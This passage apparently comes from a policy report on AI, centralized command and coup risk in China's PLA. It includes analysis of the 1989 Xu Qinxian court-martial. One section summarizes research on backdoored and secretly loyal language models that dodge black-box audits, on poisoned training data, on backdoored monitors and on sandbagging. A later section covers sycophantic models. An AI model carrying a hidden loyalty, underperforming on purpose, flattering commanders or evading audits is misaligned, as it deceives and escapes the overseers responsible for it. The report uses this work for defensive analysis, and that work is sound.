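One reply is that no office in the table can carry out a coup alone. The commission has also reduced one concentration of power. In December 2015 it created the Strategic Support Force, which according to NDU Press (2025) combined space operations with cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. In April 2024 the commission split it into three separate arms, the Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) calls the combined force a failed experiment. The main reason for the split seems to have been efficiency, but it also means that the general who runs the network no longer commands the PLA's hackers.

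How much this helps depends on whether one office checks another's work. Suppose, for illustration, that an order passes through five offices and each has an independent 5 percent chance of having a disloyal officer in the right post. If the plot needs such an officer in all five, the probability is about one in three million. If one officer can do the damage alone, the probability that at least one office has him is about 23 percent. Adding offices makes the first kind of plot harder and the second easier. Real plotters recruit one another, so the chances are not independent in practice.

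Another reply is that the party carefully vets people in sensitive positions and moves them around. The Takshashila Institution quotes the Information Support Force's public pledge to obey Xi and "never betray the trust of the party and the people". But recent cases suggest that vetting is unreliable for these posts. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reports that on August 28 the legislature also removed two former senior officers as deputies: Zhong Shaojun, who had run the General Office, and Ju Qiansheng, who had commanded the Strategic Support Force.

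Zhong's case is harder to explain away. He had served as Xi's office secretary for decades, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. Few officers could have been vetted more thoroughly, and Xi kept him working on Xi's own affairs for most of that time. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, the need for new campaigns after nearly 15 years under Xi is a sign that he has reached a limit in his pursuit of absolute control of the military.

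Still, neither Zhong nor Ju is known to have used his position for a plot, and Xi could remove both. Their cases show that the chairman can misjudge the people closest to him, but they are weak evidence that such people would turn against him.

Rotation may work less well for technical staff than for generals. A group army commander can take over another in a few weeks. An engineer who has spent six years on a command platform knows faults that no manual describes, and replacing him could make the system less reliable. The PLA is also short of skilled AI staff, so it has fewer people to rotate.

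The most convincing reply is that technicians lack the standing to be obeyed. Singh's theory supports this, because nobody would believe a network engineer who claimed to have the army's support. Even the General Office has little authority of its own. Wuthnow points out that its influence depends on its relationship with Xi, and that other bodies can resist it by withholding embarrassing information. He found signs in 2017 that officers from the old General Political Department were trying to discredit the General Office's director.

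But a technician can work for someone with the standing to give orders, or send messages that appear to come from Xi. A plot would then need a political leader, a few officers with troops and someone with access to the network, still far fewer people than if it had to win over the theater commanders one by one. It could still fail if a commander doubted the order and refused to act.

### Whether an auditor would find a hidden loyalty

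Tampering with an AI model may be harder to detect than forging an order. A forged order leaves a record that investigators can compare with what the chairman approved, but a model learns its behavior from training data and has no readable list of instructions to check.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish several kinds of tampering. An attacker may make a model worse at its job or give it a political bias, and ordinary testing should reveal both. An attacker may also install a backdoor, so that a particular signal sets off harmful behavior. Backdoors already work, and one example Banerjee and Aarne give is an autonomous weapon that spares any target carrying a certain mark. Finally, an attacker may give the model a secret loyalty, so that it looks for ways to help the attacker without waiting for a signal. They judge that current models lack the awareness and independence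 for this but may develop them in the near future.

Chinese models have been vulnerable to such tampering. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training. The text later let users get around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of widely different sizes.

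Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a model's loyalty to a specific person. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held suitable extreme views. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the conditions for it, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

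Lamerton and Roger then examined the models with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They varied how much information they gave the auditor and ran five techniques, making 30 attempts with each technique on each model.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden objective | None |
| That it might be secretly loyal to someone | None |
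| The conditions that activate the loyalty | None |
| The politician's name | 0 to 17 percent, depending on the technique and model |

An automated auditing program did little better, and could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones until it was given both the politician and the conditions. The samples were small. The loyalty also did not always appear outside the kind of conversation the models were trained on, which may have made it harder to find. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker could produce a more dependable version.

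*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of hidden behaviors. The researchers trained 56 versions of a model with 14 behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained every version to deny having anything to hide. An AI investigator then examined each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

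The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behavior. Across all tools, the investigator averaged 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that read the model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but slightly reduced success on the harder ones.

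Human auditors have done better in at least one trial. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. The AuditBench investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might find more. Nobody knows which of these test models best resembles what a capable insider would build.

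Inspecting the training data looks more promising than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When one-eighth of the data was malicious, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were malicious. When about 3 percent of the data was malicious, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but finding one malicious conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

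This method fails if the data looks harmless. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which models picked up traits from data that seemed harmless, even after researchers had filtered it. An attacker might also tamper with the software that monitors the model. In one experiment, 32 malicious examples were enough to install a backdoor in such a monitor, and its other performance declined too little for testers to notice.

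Auditors did better once they knew whom the model served, so a sensible PLA test would start with a list of people who might want to control the army. That list would include vice chairmen, theater commanders, other Politburo members and the heads of Xi's own offices. A young engineer would have to propose testing whether the targeting software favored his superior's superior, and he might reasonably fear being accused of slander or factional activity.

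Auditors would also need a standard of normal behavior. A Western evaluator might treat a strong preference for one leader as a warning sign, but a PLA model is supposed to have that preference. Someone could then tamper with the model by slightly changing what it accepts as proof that an instruction comes from Xi, and it would still pass every test of whether it obeys the chairman.

### Separate suppliers, logs and shared authorization

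Researchers have proposed safeguards for both models and people. Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, though it expects many of the principles to apply more widely. A chairman has good reason to want the safeguards that would protect him from his own staff, but he would be less interested in any that also restrict him.

Using separate suppliers would require the fewest concessions from Xi, because the PLA already buys from many firms and the commission could order the separation without giving anyone power over its chairman. Forethought recommends that armies develop AI with the help of several independent projects, so that one disloyal developer cannot compromise all their systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that the tools for testing a system should come from a different source than the system itself.

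The suppliers would have to be independent in practice. If three contractors all adapted the same open-weight model, a backdoor in that model could end up in all three products. Someone must also decide what to do when the systems disagree. If one flags a brigade's movement as unauthorized and another does not, a plotter would most want to control the office that chooses between them.

Logs would help investigators trace both misuse by people and changes to software. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programs to detect insider threats. In the PLA, such a log would record who drafted an order, who signed it, which version of a model produced the advice and who had last changed that model. A plotter could still act, but would find it harder to hide his preparations or blame a malfunction.

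A log is useful only if someone outside the office it covers reads it. The General Office is a poor choice to read it because it handles the orders and oversees the PLA's secrecy system. As with monitoring records, copies could go to several of the commission's oversight bodies, and Xi could approve this without weakening his authority. He could also ask for a short daily list of all orders issued in his name. This would need no institution above him, but it would work only if he were well enough to read the list and nobody in his office edited it first.

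The log becomes politically difficult when it covers the chairman. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that limits on access to a model's training apply to executives too. For the PLA, this would mean Xi and his personal aides could not change a command system without leaving a record that somebody else had the right to question. Inspectors currently check whether officers have carried out the chairman's decisions, but no military body has the authority to check whether he made them properly.

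Shared authorization conflicts with the chairman responsibility system most directly. Forethought argues that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggests that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. In China, even requiring military AI to follow the law would not prevent one person from having that much control, because the constitution puts the chairman in charge of the commission.

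The PLA could adopt a weaker version of the two-person rule that applied only to people below Xi. It might require two officers from different bodies to approve any software update to the command platform, or any order moving armed units into Beijing. The rule would need an exception for orders that Xi gave personally, and plotters would claim to be acting on such orders.

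## The view that personal authority decides, and what the 1989 refusal shows

A plotter who claimed to be acting on Xi's personal order would still need officers to believe and obey him. On a third view of the PLA, officers obey the person they see as the party's core leader, and his prestige, their ties to him and their fear of him matter more than rules or software. If so, centralized command would work well for a leader the officers already accept, but it could not make them accept someone else.

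### Deng's authority in 1989

Joseph Torigian, a historian of elite politics in China and the Soviet Union, makes the main case for this view in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*. In the spring of 1989, the party sent the army against protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Torigian (2026) asks how Deng Xiaoping managed this when so many senior people opposed using force. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals called for a peaceful solution, and most of the Politburo Standing Committee thought martial law was a terrible idea.

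Deng decided on martial law anyway, at a meeting in his home on May 17. The online archive 8964 Museum lists all five members of the Standing Committee as present, though Deng himself was not a member. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary and nominal party leader, refused to enforce martial law but accepted Deng's decision as legitimate. He said it was "better to have a decision".

In Torigian's explanation, power in a Leninist party flows downward from a core leader, and Deng was that core. Senior members of his generation had given their lives to the party, so rejecting Deng would have meant rejecting what gave those lives meaning. Soldiers also saw him as a natural leader because of his revolutionary record. Fear also discouraged open resistance, which would have brought harsher punishment, endangered other people and perhaps helped the party's enemies.

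Deng also chaired the Central Military Commission, so his case cannot fully show whether officers obeyed him or the office. His handover of the chairmanship to Jiang Zemin in November 1989 is a little more revealing. In a cable that month, the US Department of Defense (1989) noted that Jiang now held two of China's most important positions, but it described Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission, as one of the most powerful figures in modern Chinese politics. It still called the retired Deng the paramount leader. This was an early impression from abroad, but it fits Hu Jintao's later experience as chairman.

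Torigian doubts that Xi can count on the obedience Deng received. He asks whether the army would quickly agree to kill for a leader without the revolutionary prestige of Mao or Deng.

### Why Xi might still need rules

The reply to this view is that rules shape personal ties, which is why Xi has spent three terms building them. An officer often becomes loyal to whoever promoted him, and the work rules reserve senior appointments for the chairman. Rotation separates officers from other patrons. Request-and-report rules get them used to looking to Xi for decisions. Years of publicity about the chairman responsibility system have also taught every officer what his colleagues are supposed to believe, so a vice chairman who issued his own orders would struggle to persuade anyone that the rest of the army supported him.

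This is a good reply to the claim that rules are only decoration, but it doesn't settle whether they would hold in a crisis if officers had lost confidence in Xi. He may have made so many rules because he lacks Deng's standing. He also seems to think that procedures are not enough. Torigian writes that Xi treats every mistake in the army as fundamentally a problem of political consciousness and wants a continuous struggle to keep officers committed to the party.

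### The order of May 18, 1989

A six-hour video of the secret trial of Major General Xu Qinxian appeared online in late November 2025. It is a rare record of how officers handled a disputed order. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite formation stationed near Beijing. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to March 17, 1990. The fullest transcript, China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), breaks off during the closing arguments. The details below come from testimony in that transcript unless another source is named.

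Xu was not a habitual dissenter. He had already taken troops into Beijing three times that spring, without weapons, to help keep order.

On the morning of May 18, Zhou Yibing and Liu Zhenhua, the commander and political commissar of the Beijing Military Region, went to an emergency meeting without staff and received the martial law order in person. They brought back nothing in writing. The region was to supply 50,000 troops, including 15,000 from the 38th with 200 to 300 armored vehicles. Xu was in the hospital with a kidney stone, so the 38th offered to send its commissar, Wang Fuyi, to collect its orders, but the region insisted that the commander come.

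Liu and several colleagues gave Xu the order at about 4 p.m. Xu asked practical questions, such as which weapons to bring, and then objected. By his own account, he called the protests a mass political event that needed a political solution. If the leadership had to use force, he said, the police and the Beijing garrison would be enough, or the field army could wait outside the city as a deterrent. He also asked how troops could carry out such a task when good and bad people, soldiers and civilians, were mixed together. One of the region's officers recalled that the others were too stunned to speak for some time.

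Several witnesses said that Liu then told Xu that Deng had approved the order and Yang had delivered it. Xu did not remember this. His handwritten notes of the meeting, which the judge read aloud, record Yang's remarks at length but do not mention Deng's approval. However, Xu said he had understood that the order came from the commission.

The region's leaders pressed Xu to pass the order on, and he telephoned it to Wang over a secure line. The region's head of operations, Peng Cuifeng, had already given Wang a preliminary order. Peng called again afterward to check that Xu had left nothing out, and Liu called too. At about 7 p.m. Xu told Liu by telephone that he had passed on the order and did not want the region to contact him about it again.

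The 38th's party committee tried to win Xu back. Wang called him that night, and on May 19 a deputy commissar, Wu Yunzhong, went to the hospital and persuaded him to take part. Among other advice, Xu said the officers should tell the troops they were there to keep order and not to suppress students. But according to Torigian, Yang had decided the night before to take away Xu's command. The region had told the 38th to cut off contact with Xu while Wu was already on the road. Wu could not reach Xu by telephone until the next morning, when he told Xu to stay in the hospital.

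The army set off without Xu. A deputy commander testified that Xu's absence did not affect the preparations and that the forward headquarters reached Beijing three hours early. But crowds blocked the roads on May 20, and Peng testified that the 38th's 15,000 soldiers had failed to reach their positions. According to Wikipedia's *Xu Qinxian*, the 38th went on to play a major role in the crackdown under new leaders. In Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), the indictment dates Xu's dismissal to May 23. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

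Xu's refusal therefore seems to have delayed the army much less than the residents of Beijing did.

### Three accounts of what Xu did

| Question | Prosecution | Xu at his trial | Torigian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did Xu think should decide? | The legislature's standing committee and the State Council, because the party should not issue such an order | The Politburo, the State Council and the commission, though the legislature could also discuss it | He probably mentioned the legislature but probably did not deny the party's command of the army |
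| Did he object to an oral order? | Witnesses said he demanded a formal or written one | He suggested a written order in case his notes contained errors, and accepted that it could come later | It is unclear, but any mention of the subject could have been dangerous for him |
| Did he refuse? | Yes, and the crime was complete on May 18 | He did not want to take part himself, but his unit should carry out the order | He wavered during the preparations, which was dangerous but not a decisive showdown |
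| Did his change of mind matter? | No, because he never told the region and only the commission could let him return | He agreed to go and believed Wang would tell the region | It suggests that he might have carried out the order after all |

The witnesses against Xu agreed on most points, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most were senior officers of the region, and they gave their statements between July 1989 and January 1990. Xu pointed out that by then they had held meetings about his case and compared recollections. Xu himself had good reason to play down what he had said. Wang's notes of Xu's words, taken during their telephone call, might have settled part of the dispute, but Wang later inked over the last line because he feared that it would leak and hurt morale. The court therefore had to rely on his memory of what he had written there.

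Under questioning, Xu conceded that a commander who does not take part is not carrying out his orders. But he kept insisting that the 38th would obey the party with or without him. When the region's leaders said it would look bad to bypass the commander, Xu answered that the army did not belong to any one person and it made no difference who passed on the order. Torigian thinks the 38th's entry into Beijing without Xu supports this part of his defense.

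It also limits what the case can show about personal authority. The 38th's officers followed orders from the commission and, according to the region's witnesses, from Deng, rather than following the commander they knew. This fits Torigian's view that the core leader's authority outweighs local ties, but an army that was only following its rules would have done the same.

No Chinese statute made it a crime to disobey a martial law order, so to convict Xu, the prosecutors argued by analogy from the crime of disobeying orders in combat. Torigian observes that punishment in the party is only indirectly related to what the accused did. In his view, Yang wanted to make an example of Xu and prevent him from wavering again at a worse moment.

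### The missing signatures

In a popular version of the story, Xu refused because the order lacked a signature. According to China Digital Times' introduction, the commission's rules required both Deng and Zhao, the first vice chairman, to sign orders for any major troop movement, and Xu saw only Deng's signature. In Human Rights in China's version, Xu refused to sign the order himself.

Neither version appears in the testimony. Peng testified that there was no written order, so Xu had nothing to inspect or sign. Xu mentioned Zhao only to condemn him for supporting the protests. Zhao's absence may still have worried Xu, but defending the fallen general secretary's authority in a military court would have been reckless.

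Torigian also reports that Liu Yazhou, a prominent political commissar, said in an internal speech that Xu had refused because Zhao had not signed the order. According to Torigian, Yang acknowledged on May 24, 1989, that some people in the military believed an order was legitimate only if Deng, Zhao and Yang had all signed it. Yang's remark is the stronger evidence because he made it during the crisis. It shows that the belief existed, but not that Xu shared it or that it was correct. Neither Torigian nor China Digital Times quotes a regulation that required the signatures.

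Zhao still held his post in May. Beijing Review (1989) did not report his dismissal from the state commission, on a motion from Deng, until July. Anyone who believed the order needed three signatures therefore had grounds to think it was incomplete. The party charter did not yet include the chairman responsibility system, so an officer could honestly have been unsure.

Under the current work rules, as outsiders know them, the chairman's approval is enough to move troops. This affects capture in several ways:

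- A vice chairman who disagrees with the chairman can no longer hold up an order by refusing to sign it.
- A forger needs to fake or extort only one approval instead of three.
- Officers learn less about whether their leaders agree. In 1989 a missing signature from Zhao would have told them that the leadership had split.

A rule requiring three signatures would be dangerous in a different way, because a faction with just one signatory on its side could paralyze the army.

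The episode does not clearly support either view. Some of the officers who believed in the three signatures presumably obeyed an order they considered defective, which suggests that Deng's authority mattered more than procedure. But Yang thought the belief was important enough to discuss at the height of the crisis. Xi's long campaign to publicize the chairman responsibility system makes more sense if beliefs like this one can cause officers to hesitate.

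### Fewer people who can refuse

The order of May 18 went through several people before it reached the 38th's divisions, and each could have objected. If AI or a shorter chain of command meant that orders went through fewer people, fewer could stop an order, whether it came from the chairman or from someone who had usurped his authority.

If each person independently refuses an order with probability *r*, the order passes *n* people with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The figures below are illustrative.

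| Chance that each person refuses | Order passes five people | Order passes two people | Someone stops it, five people | Someone stops it, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 96% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 59% | 81% | 41% | 19% |
| 30% | 17% | 49% | 83% | 51% |

If each person in the chain of command has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, cutting the chain from five people to two raises the chance that the order is carried out from 59 to 81 percent. A lawful chairman would welcome this, but it also lowers the chance that someone refuses a usurper's order from 41 to 19 percent.

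Officers would probably refuse a usurper more often than the chairman. If they refused the chairman 2 percent of the time and a usurper 30 percent of the time, shortening the chain would make the chairman's orders only 6 percentage points more likely to get through, but a usurper's 32 points more likely. The view that personal authority decides is in effect the claim that these refusal rates depend mainly on whom officers believe they are obeying.

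But to refuse a usurper, an officer has to recognize him as one, and Xu's case is poor evidence that officers would. The region's chief of staff testified that Liu asked Xu to trust the order because Liu and Zhou had received it in person, and that Xu said he did. Xu objected to what the leadership wanted to do, and apparently never suspected that the order was false.

### Why refusals are not independent

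The calculation assumes that each officer decides independently, but in practice fear affects all of them at once. Suppose that in half of all crises everyone is too frightened to refuse, and in the other half each person refuses with probability 0.2. The average refusal rate is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one of five people refuses falls from 41 to 34 percent. With two people, that chance is 18 percent. If fear or shared loyalty made everyone decide the same way, the chance would be 10 percent, and removing some people from the chain would not lower it.

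Officers also imitate one another. An officer who receives an order knows that everyone above him has already obeyed it, which makes him less likely to refuse. A refusal can spread in the same way. By 11 p.m. on May 18, a foreign news agency was reporting that a general of the 38th had refused to send troops. According to the prosecution's exhibits, telegrams sent from Beijing over the following days told seven other armies that the 38th had refused to suppress the protests. The telegrams greatly exaggerated what had happened, but they help explain why Yang did not want Xu back even after Xu had changed his mind.

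Finally, superiors can replace someone who refuses. If the substitute is just as likely to refuse, both will refuse only 1 percent of the time, and an order will get past five positions about 95 percent of the time. But replacing an officer takes time and authority. Yang could remove a group army commander overnight because other officers accepted his right to do so. A usurper might not be able to, and the longer he looked for a substitute, the more time someone would have to call Beijing.

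Xu's refusal did not break the chain of command, because he passed the order on himself. His lawyers distinguished three ways for a commander to disobey: relaying the order but declining to take part, pretending to comply while obstructing his troops, or withholding the order and leading them in resisting it. They called the first, which was Xu's, the mildest because his superiors learned of it at once and could appoint someone else. According to Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), prosecutors answered that he had relayed the order only under duress. Either way, an officer like Xu would not have stopped a usurper's order, but he would at least have alerted other people that something was wrong.

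### The people who remain while AI only advises

Under PLA doctrine, a human commander makes the final decision, so a decision-support system does not remove anyone from the chain of command. An order to a land unit would still pass through every headquarters between Beijing and the battalion. Commanders and commissars at several levels could object, and the order would depend on soldiers to carry it out.

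Software could still make those people less likely to refuse. If it presented an illegal deployment as a routine response to unrest and cut each person's chance of refusing from 10 to 5 percent, the chance that at least one of five people refused would fall to 23 percent, close to the 19 percent that would result from removing three of the five. Software could also make refusal more likely by warning a commander that the commission had no approval on file.

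AI might weaken some doubts like Xu's but not others. An officer who asks how troops can tell good people from bad in a crowd might accept face-recognition software as an answer, even if the software was often wrong. But it would not address Xu's view that the protests needed a political solution, or settle who would take the blame. When Xu raised the question of blame in 1989, his superiors said they would all share responsibility, and he replied that the blame would fall on whoever was directly in charge.

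Uncrewed weapons would change more. The crowds that stopped the 38th on May 20 faced soldiers whose commanders, according to Xu's notes, wanted to avoid shooting and deaths if possible. A crowd could still block an uncrewed vehicle's path, but there would be no driver to plead with. A machine with singular loyalty would carry out orders without the doubts Xu had. Operators and technicians would still have to prepare such machines and send them out, so the loyalty of these people would matter more as the number of soldiers fell. The argument about personal authority would then be hard to separate from the argument about a few critical offices, because the leader's ties to a few dozen people might decide the outcome.

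### Evidence that would separate the three views

The most useful evidence would come from a case in which the formal commander and the leader whom officers respected were different people. Jiang's and Hu's early years come close, but they predate Xi's procedures. If a future chairman with little prestige could move troops and appoint generals as easily as Xi can, that would suggest the rules work without personal authority. If officers sought a retired leader's opinion before acting, that would support Torigian's view.

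How commanders respond to a surprising order would also be revealing. A theater commander might receive a correctly signed order to send troops into Beijing. If he obeys and the order turns out to be false, control of a few offices was enough to move troops. If software finds that nobody approved the order and stops it in time, centralized monitoring works as its defenders hope. If he refuses to move until he hears from Xi himself or from someone he trusts, personal authority matters more than the signature. Commanders may well want such reassurance in a crisis. In 1989, according to 8964 Museum, rumors that Deng was seriously ill or dead lasted until he appeared in public after the crackdown.

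The recent purges do little to settle which of the three views is right, because each can explain why nobody is known to have resisted. The fall of Miao Hua and Zhong Shaojun counts against a simple version of the third view, in which long personal ties guarantee loyalty. It does not show whether the remaining officers would obey Xi out of conviction or only out of fear.

Better evidence may exist in the PLA's records of exercises, investigations and disputed orders, but outsiders could wait a long time to see it. The video of Xu's trial took more than 35 years to become public.

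## Whether the chairman can trust what reaches him

Xi has access to the PLA's internal records, but he cannot be sure that they are true. Much of the disagreement about AI and capture depends on whether the information that reaches him is accurate. If AI accurately shows him where his units are, how well they could fight and what his generals are doing, he can use his formal authority, and centralization protects his office. If the information is false, he still gives the orders but depends on whoever shapes it. That could be the officers who write the reports, the engineers who maintain the software or the staff who choose what to show him.

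Bad information is less of a problem for the view that the chairman's control depends on his personal authority, because officers may obey a misinformed leader as readily as a well-informed one. But he still needs to know which officers would obey him, and few subordinates will tell him honestly.

### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler who punishes people for bad news will hear less of it, whether or not things have improved. Some writers call this the dictator's dilemma, a phrase the economist Ronald Wintrobe used for a ruler's difficulty in telling whether his subjects support him or only fear him. *The Dictator Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) models how distorted information affects a regime and compares the model with the gap between Soviet figures and low Western estimates.

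Suppose a battalion commander knows that his unit is not ready for combat. If he admits it, he faces a penalty of 20 (all numbers here are invented), perhaps a lost promotion. If he claims to be ready, he faces a penalty of 60 if inspectors catch him and none otherwise. If inspectors catch one liar in four, the average penalty for lying is 15, so he lies. If they catch 40 percent, it is 24, so he tells the truth. But if the leadership starts to treat an unready unit as a sign of disloyalty, the penalty for admitting the problem might rise to 30, and he would lie even if inspectors still caught 40 percent of liars.

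The chairman can get more honest reports by catching more lies, punishing lies more severely or punishing bad news less. A purge makes the last difficult. Yang points out that Zhang Youxia was purged despite his long association with Xi, and Liu Zhenli despite his low profile. For the officers who remain, it is safest to agree with Xi and keep their professional judgment to themselves. Yang expects some of them to send up distorted information, and cites the Great Leap Forward, before which political campaigns had silenced the people who might have warned Mao of the famine.

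The claim that fear of purges leads officers to file false reports is mostly a prediction from incentives, since no outsider has compared the PLA's internal reports from before and after the purges. There is better evidence for other causes. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certifications, maintenance books and proficiency reports among the PLA's problems, but they attribute them to corruption. An officer who has sold spare parts needs a false maintenance record whether or not he fears a purge. Xi's anti-corruption campaign could therefore reduce false reports that hide corruption while encouraging those made out of fear.

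### One false report, from the gun pit to the chairman

In July 2026 Hu Yulong wrote in PLA Daily about inspecting a howitzer unit in training. Several crews had secretly dug the pits that brace a gun against its recoil and covered them with loose soil. The squad leaders said the ground was hard and ready-made pits would save time in the coming assessment. After Hu objected, the crews dug their pits during the assessment itself and took ten-odd seconds longer.

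Now suppose nobody had noticed and the pits had made more difference. The numbers below are invented, and the route is a plausible guess, because outsiders do not know how the PLA's planning software gets its data.

1. The battalion must be able to fire within 8 minutes of reaching a position. It needs 11 minutes on hard ground but takes 7 with the pits already dug, and it reports 7.
2. The brigade's staff could check, but a failure would count against them too. They enter the brigade in a readiness database as fully ready. The database has no field for the state of the ground.
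3. A planning model treats the brigade as available. If its developers trained it on years of similar reports, it may also treat 7 minutes as normal, so an honest report of 11 from another unit would look like an error.
4. The model assesses a landing that needs eight brigades to be in action on time. It gives each a 95 percent chance. If these chances are independent, all eight will be on time 66 percent of the time.
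5. The theater command's staff shorten the analysis for Beijing. Xi sees a short list of options with the landing ranked first and a 66 percent chance of success beside it.

If the howitzer brigade's real chance of success is 60 percent, the landing's chance is 42 percent. If all eight brigades have exaggerated and each really has an 80 percent chance, the landing's chance falls to 17 percent, even though each brigade's exaggeration is much smaller than the resulting error. A spare brigade would not solve the problem. If the landing needed only seven of the eight brigades to succeed, Xi would see a 94 percent chance of success when the real chance was 50 percent.

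Human planners working from the same database would make the same mistake. But an experienced general might remember how hard the ground was and ask about it, and Xi now has fewer such generals around him. People may also be less likely to question a precise figure when it comes from a computer. Lim describes the distortion as "dressed in the guise of automated certainty". FPRI warns that planning tools trained on censored reports could lead China to enter a war over Taiwan overestimating its strength, and compares this to Russia's miscalculations in Ukraine.

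Xi could try to correct for exaggeration by discounting every report by the same amount. This would work if all units exaggerated equally. But if some are honest, the discount makes them look worse than they are, which gives them a reason to exaggerate next time.

### Reports from people and data from sensors

Lim argues that inflated reporting mainly affects systems that use human reports, such as readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Software that tracks submarines or recognizes ships learns mostly from sensor data, which an inflated readiness report does not change. The systems most exposed are therefore the decision-support tools that might compensate for commanders the leadership does not trust.

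The same distinction helps clarify what the chairman would need to know to prevent capture. The table applies it to four questions. Its entries are inferences about what an officer could do.

| What the chairman wants to know | Likely main source | How an officer could mislead him |
|---|---|---|
| Where a brigade is | Satellite images and vehicle trackers | Use decoys or switch off trackers |
| Whether its equipment works | Maintenance records and some onboard sensors | Invent entries or borrow parts for the inspection |
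| Whether it could win a battle | Exercise results and commanders' assessments | Script the exercise or score it leniently |
| Whether its commander is loyal | Personnel files, informants and phone records | Profess loyalty or accuse a rival |

Sensors could catch a plotter who moves troops toward the capital, as supporters of centralization hope. Loyalty is much harder to measure. Phone records may show that two generals talk every week, but someone still has to judge whether they are plotting or planning an exercise.

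People also influence how sensor data is processed and reported. They label the images that train the software, and they decide how suspicious a movement must be to set off an alert and who receives the alert.

### What PLA Daily prints about bad data

Lim looked for signs that the PLA recognizes the problem in the same collection of about 57,000 PLA Daily articles he used to count statements about human authority. About 340 of them link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance. The number rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Articles mentioning AI also became more common, but much more slowly, so the share of AI articles that discussed data rose from about 1 percent in 2018 to 3 percent in 2025.

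In the technical discussion, some writers warn that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluations but is of little use.

PLA Daily writers also discuss dishonesty. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first six months of 2026. With numbers this small, a single campaign could explain the increase, and disciplinary rules that took effect in January 2026 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Terms for false or concealed reporting are more common, appearing in 50 to 70 articles a year.

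Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found no article that connects pressure from the purges to corrupted military data. More than a hundred articles discuss AI and data integrity together, but the ones he found were about fraud in civilian statistics, deliberate manipulation by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

Lim offers two explanations for this silence. PLA writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because they would have to say in the commission's own newspaper that the chairman's campaign encourages officers to lie. Or the PLA may not have recognized the connection. Lim says no one can tell from open sources which explanation is right, and he doesn't rely on the second.

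The first reading seems more likely. The leadership knows that units fake their results, because it has made rules against faking. Hu's article presents political rectification, the current campaign to enforce discipline and loyalty, as a remedy for faking. A writer who called political pressure a cause of false reports would contradict the campaign in print.

On this reading, the PLA may still be working on the problem in classified reports or internal journals. Lim replies that an army that cannot name a problem in its own press cannot debate it or spread a remedy there. That is a real handicap, but a smaller one than not seeing the problem. Keyword searches can also miss articles that make the point indirectly, as a cautious officer probably would.

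### Models that flatter their users

Even with accurate data, a model may produce the answers a commander wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In the June 2026 article that called sycophancy a "severe threat", PLA Daily also warned that it is far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. According to Liu, the newspaper listed command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk. Sycophantic output could confirm a choice the commander had already made, distort the assessment behind it and leave out alternatives.

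A day before the article appeared, CCTV News explained to a general audience why models flatter users. Developers train many models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them. Zheng Xiaolong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that developers could reduce flattery but might not be able to eliminate it with this method. Tian Tian, who works on AI safety, said that models rarely get clear facts wrong but lean toward the user's preference when a question is ambiguous. A model is therefore more likely to give a flattering answer when asked whether a brigade is ready than when asked how many missiles it has.

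How sycophantic a model appears depends on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects results from earlier studies. In one, models agreed with users' false claims 63.7 percent of the time on average. In another, models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test and the least on another, so a commander could not choose a safe model from a single ranking.

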